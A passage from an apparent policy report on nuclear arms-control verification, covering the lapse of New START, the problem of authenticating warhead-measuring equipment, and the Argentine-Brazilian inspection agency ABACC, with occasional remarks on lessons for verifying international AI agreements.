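According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the commission was modeled closely on START I's commission and also drew on experience with the INF Treaty's. Like the INF commission, it had no neutral member. Its work was confidential, so outsiders know little about which disputes it settled. In one complaint that became public, Russia said in 2018 that it could not confirm that the United States had made certain converted bombers and submarine launch tubes unusable for nuclear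 weapons. The United States maintained that it had followed the treaty, and nobody had the authority to rule on the dispute.

### How the inspections ended

Both governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the inspections never resumed. In August 2022, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt. It argued that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms.

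The treaty allowed a state to exempt sites from inspection in exceptional circumstances. In its analysis for the Senate, the United States expected such exemptions to be infrequent and gave as examples an air base supporting a military operation and a site badly damaged by a natural disaster. Russia used the clause to exempt all its sites at once. The host decided whether to invoke the clause, and the inspecting side could only complain to a commission in which the host had an equal say.

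The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) accuses Russia of failing since 2022 to allow inspections or hold meetings of the treaty's commission. On February 28, 2023, Russia formally notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty. It stopped sending data and notifications the same day but promised to keep to the limits on weapons. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and proposed an emergency session of the commission in March, which Russia rejected.

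The United States responded by withholding its March 2023 data update and, from June 1, its notifications. The reciprocity that had helped keep INF inspections fair depends on both sides valuing access. Russia had already chosen to give up American data, so the threat of losing that data could not persuade it to resume participation.

### What Washington could certify without inspectors

The State Department had to tell the Senate every year whether it could certify that Russia was complying, and for 2024 it said it could not. Without Russian declarations, the department had no agreed starting figure for deployed warheads, and without inspections, it could not check the number on individual missiles. It also lacked notifications of missiles going into storage or submarines going into long-term maintenance, which would have revealed changes in the total.

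American intelligence still gave the U.S. State Department high confidence that Russia had not undertaken any large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. But Russia's last declaration had put it close to the limit of 1,550 warheads. The department judged that Russia had probably stayed close for much of the year and might at times have exceeded the limit by a small number. It called this a serious compliance concern, but did not conclude that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security.

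National technical means could therefore replace inspectors for detecting a large expansion of Russia's deployed force, which mattered most militarily. They could not establish whether Russia was a few warheads over the legal limit of 1,550. The department acknowledged that some doubt about the precise number would have remained even with inspections and data, and ten samples a year could easily have missed a small excess.

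Deploying many more warheads presumably involves work at many silos or submarines, which satellites might detect. A forbidden training run has no such outward signs, so satellites would be a poorer fallback in an AI agreement.

The State Department's assessment was also one party's judgment, and part of the evidence was in a classified annex, so another government could not check it. Russia declined to discuss the American concerns or provide information that might have answered them.

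### After the treaty

New START expired on February 5, 2026, and its terms did not allow a further extension. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in place for a time. Washington was not interested and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast episode from two days after the expiry, mentioned a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a future agreement.

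Those six months passed without a new treaty. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

On November 19, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limits on nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also gave no date for the dialogue. China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either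 with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). As of early December 2026, the United States and Russia have no agreed limit on their long-range nuclear weapons and no right to inspect each other's.

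## Measuring equipment that two rivals must both accept

New START inspectors only had to count covered objects, not confirm that any of them contained a nuclear weapon. A treaty on dismantling warheads would require that confirmation, because the host could otherwise hand over dummies and keep the real warheads in a secret reserve. To tell a warhead from a good dummy, inspectors need an instrument that measures something the host keeps secret.

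The host fears that the measuring equipment will spy on it, and the inspecting side fears that the host has rigged it. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), concern about leaks has kept states from checking warheads with such equipment for more than fifty years. Devices for checking AI data centers raise the same fears ("Checking data centers with each side's own equipment").

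### Certification and authentication

*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines certification as the process by which the host gains confidence that a device is safe near nuclear weapons and neither stores nor transmits secrets. It defines authentication as the process by which the inspecting side gains confidence that the device works as it should and that nobody has tampered with it.

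One side's private check of a measuring device can undo the other's. Suppose American engineers build a detector, test it and give it to Russia for certification. Russian engineers open it in private to look for a hidden transmitter. When the Americans get it back, they can't be sure the Russians haven't altered it. If they take it home for another private check, Russia can't be sure they haven't added a transmitter. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) points out that both sides will insist on the last private inspection, but only one can have it.

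Vavrek and colleagues describe how a host could cheat if it had a few hours alone with a radiation detector and its computer. It could alter a standard software library so that the computer counted a random 10 percent of the gamma rays twice during the inspection. The host could then remove about 10 percent of the nuclear material from a warhead without changing the total count much, and ten such warheads would supply enough for roughly one more. The measurement program's hash would still match because the program would be unchanged.

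New START dealt with this problem for simple neutron detectors. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the host had up to eight hours to partly take apart each detector set the inspectors brought, with the inspecting side's representatives present. Neither side could open the tamper-proof containers that held the sets at the airport without the other's representatives present. Each arriving team chose one of up to three sets and checked that its sensitivity was within 15 percent of the laboratory value. If all the containers showed signs of tampering, the team could use a spare set it had brought.

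If the two governments agreed to use the host's detectors, the roles were reversed. The inspecting side received a sample to examine, and it could take sets apart and put its own seals on them.

According to Vavrek and colleagues, these checks showed that a detector could count neutrons, but they hardly tested the software in its counter. An instrument that measures real warheads would probably need more complicated software, which would give the host more places to hide a change.

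### The Joint Verification Experiment

A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited the size of underground nuclear tests, but disagreement over how to measure them delayed its ratification. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how weapons scientists from both countries helped settle the disagreement. They planned one nuclear explosion in each country, with American and Soviet teams measuring both on site.

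The United States preferred to measure the energy of an explosion with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electrical pulses sent along the cable show how quickly it shortens. Scientists calculate the energy from this speed.

The first explosion took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on September 14. The US Air Force flew 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment to Semipalatinsk, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. The Soviets also invited the Americans to bring their own drilling rig and drill the hole to American standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

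Because each team brought its own instruments, neither had to rely on a device the other had built. A faulty or rigged instrument would also probably have given a different result from the other side's. On the day of the second test, the White House said that CORRTEX had proved effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). That statement is weak evidence by itself, because the White House had favored CORRTEX all along. Stronger evidence came when the two governments later agreed on verification rules and ratified the treaty in 1990.

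This solution works better for explosions than for warheads. The treaty limited the size of a test, so both sides had to know that size, and each could measure it with its own equipment. But a detailed measurement of a warhead may itself be the information its owner wants to keep secret.

### The Black Sea experiment

On July 5, 1989, American physicists put a radiation detector on a launch tube of the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta. The tube held a cruise missile with a nuclear warhead. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had arranged the experiment with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. According to Cochran's *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011), Gorbachev had ordered officials to provide the warhead even though Yuli Khariton, who directed a Soviet weapons laboratory, strongly objected.

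The Americans used a germanium detector, which identifies radioactive isotopes by the characteristic energies of the gamma rays they emit. It detected uranium-235 and plutonium-239 from about 70 centimeters away. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, estimated that it could probably have done so from four meters. They also warned that a thick layer of tungsten inside the tube could have hidden the warhead, although inspectors could discover this with a simple test.

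Soviet scientists tried several detectors of their own. Two helicopters with neutron detectors flew past the ship at about 30 and 80 meters, and both located the warhead in the correct part of the ship. Two other Soviet instruments failed to detect it. Hosts have reason to worry about such equipment, because the Soviet side had already used the helicopter system in 1978 and 1979 to find nuclear weapons on American warships in the Mediterranean, according to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990).

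The Soviet hosts limited the American recording to ten minutes to protect the warhead's design, and a KGB officer stood over the physicists to enforce the limit. Cochran and Fetter collected about 24 minutes of data by adding setup and calibration periods before the official start. A time limit gives little protection if the host can't tell calibration from measurement.

Fetter and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the warhead from the data. Many designs fitted, including some with three kilograms of plutonium and some with six, so they concluded that such a measurement could not reveal sensitive details. Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California started from American warhead designs and calculated which would best match the recorded gamma rays. Cochran heard that they had identified a two-stage weapon fueled largely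 by highly enriched uranium, which he thought did not harm Soviet security. They had learned more from the same data because they already knew how warheads work. A host that certifies an instrument therefore has to guess what the other side's experts could learn from its readings.

### The Trilateral Initiative

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002, so that the IAEA could monitor material from dismantled weapons while the material's form was still secret. Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy and one of the initiative's founders, had led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada in 1988.

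*The Trilateral Initiative* is an account by Shea, who headed the IAEA office responsible for the work. The three parties first looked for a measurement that could not reveal any secrets. They found none, so they agreed to put sensitive instruments behind an information barrier and compare the readings with public limits. A container would pass if it held plutonium, if it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240 (the ratio that marks weapons material), and if the total mass exceeded a minimum agreed for the site.

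Suppose the minimum was two kilograms and a container held four, with a ratio of 15 to 1. The instruments behind the barrier would register these figures, but the inspectors would see only that the container had passed.

The parties decided not to check whether an object was a warhead or part of one. That would have required a genuine warhead for comparison and raised much greater worries about secrecy. A container could therefore pass even if its plutonium had never been in a weapon. The test could show that a state had put weapons-grade plutonium under monitoring, but not that it had dismantled a particular warhead.

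In 2002, the joint working group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent IAEA verification. The parties had also drafted a model legal agreement, which Laura Rockwood of Harvard's Belfer Center thinks governments could still use. But neither Russia nor the United States ever submitted material under it.

Shea blames politics for most of this. Technical differences between Russia and the United States had slowed the work, and a separate plutonium agreement between them in 2000 drew attention away from it. Then the Bush administration declined to support a disarmament program that included the initiative, and Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. In Shea's words, the new administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

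The working group found no technical problem, but it was judging its own work, and the IAEA never tried the system on a real stockpile. Specialists have since been less confident. In 2012, MacArthur and colleagues listed several parts of authentication that still needed development, and in 2024 Vavrek and colleagues called authentication an open problem.

### Joint design and simple parts

An information barrier makes authentication harder because it hides the readings that would show inspectors whether the device works. MacArthur and colleagues therefore want both sides to design the device together. Usually one side builds a device and the other must accept it, as with the American X-ray machine at Votkinsk. In a joint design, neither side may include a part that the other does not fully understand, and each keeps an identical reference copy. Either side can veto the design. Joint design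 works only if both governments want the agreement to succeed, which MacArthur and colleagues assume.

Both sides must also be able to check the finished device. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, note that a modern chip can have millions of parts about 50 nanometers in size, too small to show up in X-ray images. They instead built an information barrier from about 500 ordinary electrical parts, such as resistors and transistors, which inspectors can X-ray or cut open.

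A generator sends a pulse of neutrons through the object toward a detector. Slower neutrons arrive later, so a neutron's arrival time gives its energy, and each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies. A circuit lets signals through only during time windows that both sides have agreed on, and discards the rest before anything can record them. A row of lights shows how many neutrons the circuit has counted. Only 15 of the circuit's parts ever carry the full signal.

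Inspectors compare the count with one from a reference warhead, which could come from a randomly chosen deployed weapon. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness stays in the beam for both measurements, so the inspectors can compare the two objects but can't work out what either contains. In tests, plates of highly enriched uranium gave consistent counts, while depleted uranium, used in place of a dummy warhead, gave a different count.

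Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could still swap a part at the factory or during shipping. They also leave open how to authenticate the detector, its power supply, the cables and the neutron generator.

Simple instruments have a good record in inspections. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, designed a neutron detector in the late 1980s for the INF Treaty. Inspectors used it to tell an SS-25, with one warhead, from an SS-20, with three, by the pattern of neutrons coming through the canister. They later used the same equipment under START I and New START. By the time Sandia replaced it, staff were calling retired suppliers for spare parts, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*.

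### One copy to use, others to take apart

Random selection avoids the dispute over who gets the last private inspection. The host certifies several identical copies of a device. The inspecting side then picks one for the measurement and takes one or more others home to dismantle. Both sides seal the rest as spares. The host can accept any choice because it has certified every copy. The copies that leave the country have never measured a warhead, so they contain no secrets.

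Suppose the host has rigged one of ten copies, and the inspectors use one and dismantle three. They have a 10 percent chance of using the rigged copy and a 30 percent chance of dismantling it. Otherwise it stays among the six spares. The host could also rig more copies:

| Rigged copies out of ten | Chance that inspectors use one | Chance that they dismantle at least one | Chance that they use one and dismantle none |
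|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 53% | 13% |
| 5 | 50% | 92% | 6% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The host's best chance of cheating undetected is 13 percent, which it gets by rigging two copies, but this carries a 53 percent chance of exposure. If the host instead rigs one of ten new copies for each of ten inspections, it can expect to succeed about once, but its chance of escaping discovery throughout is only about 3 percent (0.7¹⁰).

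These figures assume that engineers who take apart a rigged copy always notice the change, which is much more plausible for a board of 500 large parts than for a modern chip. MacArthur and colleagues add that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that how to carry it out in practice is not well understood.

### Seals and joint custody

Random selection fails if the host can swap the chosen copy before the measurement. The inspecting side must therefore control that copy from selection until use, and control the copies for dismantling until they reach its own laboratory. The host must also control the certified copies until the inspection, which is easier because the equipment is in its own building. The inspecting side relies on seals and tamper-proof cases, ideally with the equipment kept in a room that neither side can enter alone.

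Vavrek and colleagues assume that a state could defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace, so they propose an additional test. Before handing over a device, the inspecting side runs it through a secret, random series of settings, such as different voltages and measuring times, and records the results. It repeats the series when it gets the device back. Radioactive decay is random, so the two sets of results never match exactly, but a difference too large to be due to chance suggests tampering. The test detected two kinds of tampering in the laboratory. It could miss malicious code that deletes itself after the inspection, so they suggest also running the test just before the measurement, if the treaty allows.

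### What a neutral party added

Joint design, simple parts, random selection and shared custody all work without a neutral party. The inspectors can make the random selection themselves once the host has finished certifying the copies of the equipment. The Joint Verification Experiment involved only the two governments, and the Black Sea experiment involved only a private American group and its Soviet partners.

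The Trilateral Initiative included a neutral body, the IAEA, as the inspector, not because the two states needed a neutral party to vouch for the device. The IAEA's presence also required stricter secrecy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and Shea explains that this obligation extends to the IAEA. Its inspectors therefore would not have been allowed to see weapon secrets even if Washington and Moscow had been willing to show them.

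A neutral laboratory would be more useful if the two sides disagreed about tampering. Suppose American engineers dismantle a copy at home and find an extra part. They may be sure that Russia put it there, but Russia can reply that the Americans added it after the copy left Russia, and a third government has no way to tell who is right. The two sides could avoid this by opening the copy together, although the host would then see how the other side looks for tampering.

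## Argentina and Brazil: the inspection agency ABACC

Argentina and Brazil share an inspection agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear plants. During these visits the inspectors work for the agency, whereas American and Soviet inspectors reported to their own governments, which then argued over the results. ABACC began inspections in 1992 and is still the only nuclear safeguards agency that two states run jointly.

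### Two secret enrichment programs

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from less than 1 percent in natural uranium. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent and a bomb needs about 90 percent, but the same kind of plant can produce both. In the early 1980s, Argentina developed an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu and Brazil developed one at Iperó, both in secret and without IAEA inspectors. Neither country had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Both governments thought it unfair that the treaty let five powers keep their nuclear weapons.

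The worst quarrel between Argentina and Brazil in the 1970s was over the Itaipu dam, which Brazil was building on the Paraná River. Argentina feared that it would leave too little water for a dam of its own downstream. The two countries' nuclear engineers still stayed in touch. In 1974, Jorge Cosentino, who ran Argentina's Atucha power plant, hosted a delegation from Brazil's war college and recommended technical cooperation, partly because it would answer foreign suspicions that either country wanted a bomb. Brazil's foreign minister also saw the benefits, but President Ernesto Geisel wrote on the minister's memorandum that cooperation would have to wait until "pending issues", including Itaipu, were resolved, according to *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history based on Argentine, Brazilian and German archives.

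Argentina and Brazil settled the water dispute in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. When Argentina fought Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982, Brazil stayed officially neutral but handled Argentina's consular affairs in London and made it harder for British warships to refuel. Military rule ended in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985.

Some distrust remained in 1985, when a former Brazilian military minister told a newspaper that Brazil would have its first nuclear bomb in 1990. That November, Presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil met at Iguaçu and set up a joint commission on nuclear policy. Two of ABACC's directors told Dunlap (2022, *ABACC to the future*) that a group of technical experts met every month, alternating between the countries, to work out a common way of accounting for nuclear material. Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu in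 1987, and Alfonsín visited Iperó in 1988.

These visits verified very little, because a president on a guided tour can't tell how much uranium a plant has produced. They did show that each government would let its rival into a plant it had recently kept secret.

### Why the two countries created an agency

The simplest proposal was for each country to inspect the other's plants directly. Paul Findley, a US congressman, suggested this in 1977, along with a promise by both not to develop nuclear explosives. Argentina liked the idea, partly because it hoped to reassure Canada, an important supplier of its nuclear technology. Brazil dismissed it as one citizen's private initiative. In 1985, Argentina's Alfonsín government proposed a similar bilateral system that would be independent of the IAEA but credible to it.

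In 1974, while negotiating the sale of eight reactors to Brazil, West Germany had suggested a regional organization called SUDATOM. The model was Euratom, the European body that inspects civil nuclear plants in its member states ("Euratom and the IAEA: two inspectorates for the same plants"). Brazil was not convinced, but in 1986 Argentina revived the name SUDATOM for an organization that other Latin American countries could join.

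In 1990, under Presidents Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, experts from both countries drafted the Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, a shared set of rules for keeping and checking records. They expected Brazil's nuclear commission to inspect Argentine plants and Argentina's commission to inspect Brazilian ones. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian safeguards expert who later headed ABACC, recalled that the negotiators then came to fear that if Brazilian officials found something suspicious in an Argentine plant, the finding itself could start a conflict between the two governments. The presidents therefore announced in late 1990 that a separate organization would run the system, which surprised the scientists drafting it.

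Argentina and Brazil decided that direct mutual inspection was too risky, even though their relations were improving. The United States and the Soviet Union had handled the same risk by having inspectors sign only factual reports and leaving the conclusions to diplomats.

The agency was also meant to act as a buffer between the two countries and the rest of the world. Bernardino Campos, a former Brazilian naval officer, compared it to cotton that keeps two crystals from knocking against each other. According to *“A verification cotton” between crystals*, Brazil wanted outsiders to be able to check its program but worried that international inspectors would steal its technology.

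### The agreements of 1991

On July 18, 1991, in Guadalajara, Mexico, Argentina and Brazil signed the agreement that created ABACC. They promised to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and to forgo all nuclear explosives, including those meant for peaceful uses such as digging canals, because their technology can't be distinguished from that of a bomb. The agreement took effect on December 12.

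The next day, the two countries and ABACC signed the Quadripartite Agreement with the IAEA. It took effect in March 1994 and gives the IAEA the right and duty to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in both countries. Argentina and Brazil thus accepted a neutral auditor almost as soon as they agreed to inspect each other. They joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only later in the 1990s.

### Who runs ABACC and who inspects

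A commission of four members, two from each country, governs the agency, so neither country can outvote the other. In 2022, each country had one member from its foreign ministry and one from its nuclear authority. The commission supervises a secretariat in Rio de Janeiro with six Argentine and six Brazilian officials. The two most senior, one from each country, swap the posts of secretary and deputy secretary every year. The countries contribute equally to the budget, which was about $5 million a year when Dunlap wrote.

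The inspectors are part-time. Each government nominates people who work in its own nuclear industry, the commission appoints them, and the secretariat calls them up for particular missions. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine inspectors; 27 of the Brazilians and 28 of the Argentines went on missions that year. The agency argues that their day jobs make them better inspectors. Sonia Fernández Moreno, one of the directors Dunlap interviewed, said they know the technical details of the plants they visit, while IAEA inspectors sometimes do not.

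These inspectors have a conflict of interest, since a Brazilian engineer who reports a problem in Argentina may have to receive Argentine inspectors at home. Fear of retaliation could make both sides lenient, but knowing that competent people from the other country will soon examine their own plants could also make them careful. ABACC's records do not show which effect is stronger.

### One inspection, from accounting report to conclusion

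Suppose a Brazilian fuel factory began the year with 20,000 kilograms of uranium, received 30,000 and shipped 28,000. Its books should show 22,000 kilograms, but when the staff take stock, they measure 21,990. Accountants call the missing ten kilograms "material unaccounted for". If the uranium is enriched to 4 percent, the gap contains 0.4 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's alarm threshold for uranium at this enrichment, which it calls a significant quantity, is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, or 1,875 kilograms of this factory's uranium. Small errors in weighing and sampling could easily explain a ten-kilogram gap. The inspectors have to find out whether the 21,990 kilograms are there and whether the records of receipts and shipments are true.

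According to NTI, an American organization with a reference site on arms control treaties, Brazil regularly sends ABACC a report of every change in the factory's stock, for instance once a month. About once a year, it also sends a list of everything in the factory and a balance for the whole period. ABACC's accounting officers can compare the factory's shipments with what the receiving power plant reported. In 2024, the agency processed 579 such reports from the two countries.

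The secretariat then calls up Argentine inspectors and arranges the visit with the IAEA, whose inspectors may come along. At the factory, the team compares Brazil's reports with the factory's records. Inspectors count and identify the containers, measure uranium with portable instruments, and take samples for laboratory analysis. They also check the cameras and seals that earlier inspectors left. ABACC has no laboratory of its own, so an Argentine laboratory may analyze a sample from Brazil. Some visits come at short notice and on random dates, so a factory that was missing uranium could not count on having time to borrow some from another site.

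The inspectors return to Rio and write a report. The secretariat evaluates it and sends the result to Brazil's nuclear authority. If routine visits have not given ABACC enough information, or a serious discrepancy remains, it can carry out a special inspection, with access to additional information or places.

ABACC reaches a joint conclusion about compliance, unlike the inspection bodies under the missile treaties. For 2024, its secretariat found no evidence that either country had broken its commitments. But half of the secretariat's officials come from the country under inspection, so outsiders can't treat its conclusion as that of a disinterested auditor.

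This accounting works because taking uranium from a factory leaves less of it there. The same method would work for AI chips but not for model weights, because copying weights leaves the original in place.

### The record so far

In 2025, ABACC had 75 facilities under safeguards and 98 inspectors, who carried out 119 inspections, according to figures on ABACC's website. The annual report for 2024 gives more detail:

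| 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 |
| Checks of the full inventory | 30 | 18 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check a facility's design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspection effort, in inspector-days | 156 | 387 |

Brazil had half as many facilities as Argentina but received about two and a half times as many inspector-days (one inspector working for one day). One reason was the transfer of spent fuel at the Angra 2 power plant, which required inspectors to be there almost continuously from April to September. Brazil also received 15 of the 17 unannounced inspections, presumably because its enrichment plants are among the most sensitive sites in either country. The two countries have the same rights, but inspectors spend more time where the risk is greater. Under New START, by contrast, both sides had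 the same yearly quota of inspections.

### Two agencies in the same plants

ABACC and the IAEA must both verify the same material. The Quadripartite Agreement requires them to avoid unnecessary duplication but reach independent conclusions. In practice, they share much of the work. ABACC's inspectors coordinate the agencies' joint inspections, and both agencies audit accounts with software that ABACC developed. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries in 2024. ABACC reported that in December 2025, six inspectors from each agency took a course together on Brazil's enrichment plants.

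Marzo recalled that the IAEA's inspectors at first doubted ABACC's ability to do technical verification, and that it took three years to convince them.

The shared equipment limits how independent the two conclusions can be. If somebody tampered with a shared camera without leaving a trace, both agencies would see the same false pictures. The agreement reduces this danger by having the IAEA make some measurements of its own and judge how well ABACC's system works. Unlike ABACC, which answers to a commission that the two countries appoint, the IAEA can also refer a country it finds in breach to the UN Security Council.

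Other governments also needed the IAEA in case Argentina and Brazil cheated together. In the 1980s, some American and West European observers worried that the two countries would jointly build a bomb. Argentine and Brazilian inspectors would have had every reason to keep quiet about such a project, unlike the IAEA's.

### The covered centrifuges at Resende

The most serious public dispute over inspections in either country was between Brazil and the IAEA. Brazil's commercial enrichment plant at Resende uses centrifuges developed by the Brazilian navy. These cylinders spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 gathers near the wall and can be separated. In 2004, while preparing to open the plant, Brazil kept the centrifuges behind panels and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them.

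Brazil said it had to protect its own valuable technology. Some critics abroad suspected that the panels hid a design copied from a foreign manufacturer. The IAEA was investigating Iran's secret enrichment work at the time, and Iran could have cited any concession to Brazil as a precedent.

Inspectors can account for uranium without seeing inside a centrifuge, by weighing and sampling the cylinders of gas that enter and leave the plant. But a host that wanted to remove enriched uranium secretly would need an undeclared pipe or valve. To make weapons-grade uranium, it would probably have to change the connections so that the gas passed through more centrifuges. Inspectors therefore most need to see the piping. Under the compromise Brazil and the IAEA reached in late 2004, the centrifuges stayed covered, but inspectors could see more of the surrounding pipes, valves and connections.

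This is an example of managed access, in which rules let inspectors see what they need while the host covers or withholds the rest. Inspectors make up for some of what they can't see by wiping surfaces for uranium particles, which can reveal enrichment to a higher level than the host declared. ABACC collected 56 of these samples in the two countries in 2024. Unannounced visits also help, because they leave the host little time to restore altered pipes.

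The compromise needed the approval of both Argentina and the IAEA, which acted on behalf of states that had no inspectors of their own in Brazil. An arrangement can satisfy a neighboring rival that has visited the plant for years and may have similar technology to protect, but still leave other governments unconvinced.

### The Additional Protocol

After discovering Iraq's secret nuclear program in 1991, the IAEA asked its members to accept an Additional Protocol to their safeguards agreements. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so they can look for undeclared material and activities as well as check declared ones. Brazil has refused to sign. It argues that it already accepts two sets of inspectors and a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons, and that the nuclear powers should disarm before asking others for more. Its navy also has secrets to protect.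 Like Brazil, Argentina did not sign for many years.

Both countries could have lost access to foreign technology because of the refusal. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, was tightening its conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment. In June 2011, the group recognized the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative to the protocol, according to NTI.

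The decision was a diplomatic success for ABACC, but it gave inspectors no new powers. The Quadripartite Agreement had been in force since 1994 and was designed mainly for declared material. Luers, in *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone*, reports that some specialists would like ABACC's mandate to include verifying that there are no undeclared activities. Regular visits to 75 known facilities reveal little about undeclared ones, and hidden data centers present the same difficulty for AI agreements.

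### Fuel for a Brazilian submarine

Brazil is designing a nuclear-powered submarine with conventional weapons. The Quadripartite Agreement allows this use of nuclear material, but ordinary safeguards don't suit it because inspectors can't count the fuel in a submarine on patrol, and the designs of the reactor and its fuel are military secrets. A state could, in principle, claim that uranium was in a submarine while using it for a bomb.

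Article 13 of the agreement therefore requires a state to arrange special procedures with the IAEA before it uses safeguarded material in this way. It must also make clear that none of this material will go into weapons while the procedures apply. Brazil asked for talks in December 2021 and submitted a proposal in May 2022, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024). ABACC has taken part since the first meeting. The IAEA visited the relevant sites later in 2022 and presented its own ideas for checking the fuel while protecting secrets.

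Most of the technical work so far has been on a land-based prototype of the reactor. Pesquisa FAPESP reported that the navy plans to test the propulsion system with steam from an ordinary boiler before loading any nuclear fuel. Early access helps inspectors because they can compare the building with its plans before concrete and machinery hide parts of it. In September 2024, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA tested a procedure for making these comparisons without exposing sensitive technology.

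Any arrangement will go to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, so Argentina and Brazil can't settle the matter between themselves. Other governments care because the first arrangements of this kind will set a precedent. Australia, which is planning nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, is negotiating its own. InDepthNews mentions South Korea and Japan as countries that might follow.

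In 2026, the EU told the board that the IAEA was still consulting with the states that planned such programs. On November 3, ABACC hosted a meeting of the committee that oversees the Quadripartite Agreement, but by early December neither Brazil nor the IAEA had announced an arrangement for the submarine's fuel. They have time, because the submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, according to *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026).

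### Did inspections create the trust?

Dunlap credits ABACC with giving Argentina and Brazil the confidence they needed to commit firmly to remaining without nuclear weapons. The agency gave each country regular access to plants that the other had recently kept secret, and both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty within seven years of the agency's creation. If Dunlap is right, rivals can start inspecting each other while they are still suspicious, and the inspections will gradually reduce that suspicion.

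The order of events better fits the opposite reading, that trust led to inspection. The two countries settled the dispute over the dams 12 years before they created ABACC. In the years between, Brazil helped Argentina during a war, both countries returned to civilian rule, and their presidents toured each other's enrichment plants. In September 1990, before ABACC had inspected anything, Collor closed a shaft in the Amazon that the Brazilian military had intended for a nuclear test. ABACC's own account, *Messages from the Secretaries*, also says that the agency arose from a process of building mutual trust.

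Geisel's 1974 note supports the same conclusion, because he refused even technical cooperation until the political quarrel was over. Sarney, too, left formal inspections to his successor because the Brazilian military opposed them. Small steps toward openness can still help. In the 1980s, visits by engineers and presidents came before the treaty and probably made it easier to sign. But by the time professional inspectors arrived, the two governments had already decided that they did not want an arms race.

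ABACC may have done more to preserve trust than to create it. Its inspections have continued through economic crises and many changes of government, and it completed its full inspection plan in 2020 despite the pandemic. The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other that year and never resumed. The comparison is limited, though, because Argentina and Brazil still wanted the inspections, while by 2022 Russia no longer did.

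### Rivals, but not enemies

Dunlap quotes a description of Argentina and Brazil as "rivals rather than mortal enemies". They had competed for influence in South America since the nineteenth century, and their armed forces planned for war with each other. But neither had nuclear weapons, so neither had to fear that inspectors would help the other plan a disarming strike. By contrast, Washington and Moscow had thousands of warheads aimed at each other while their officers inspected each other's bases.

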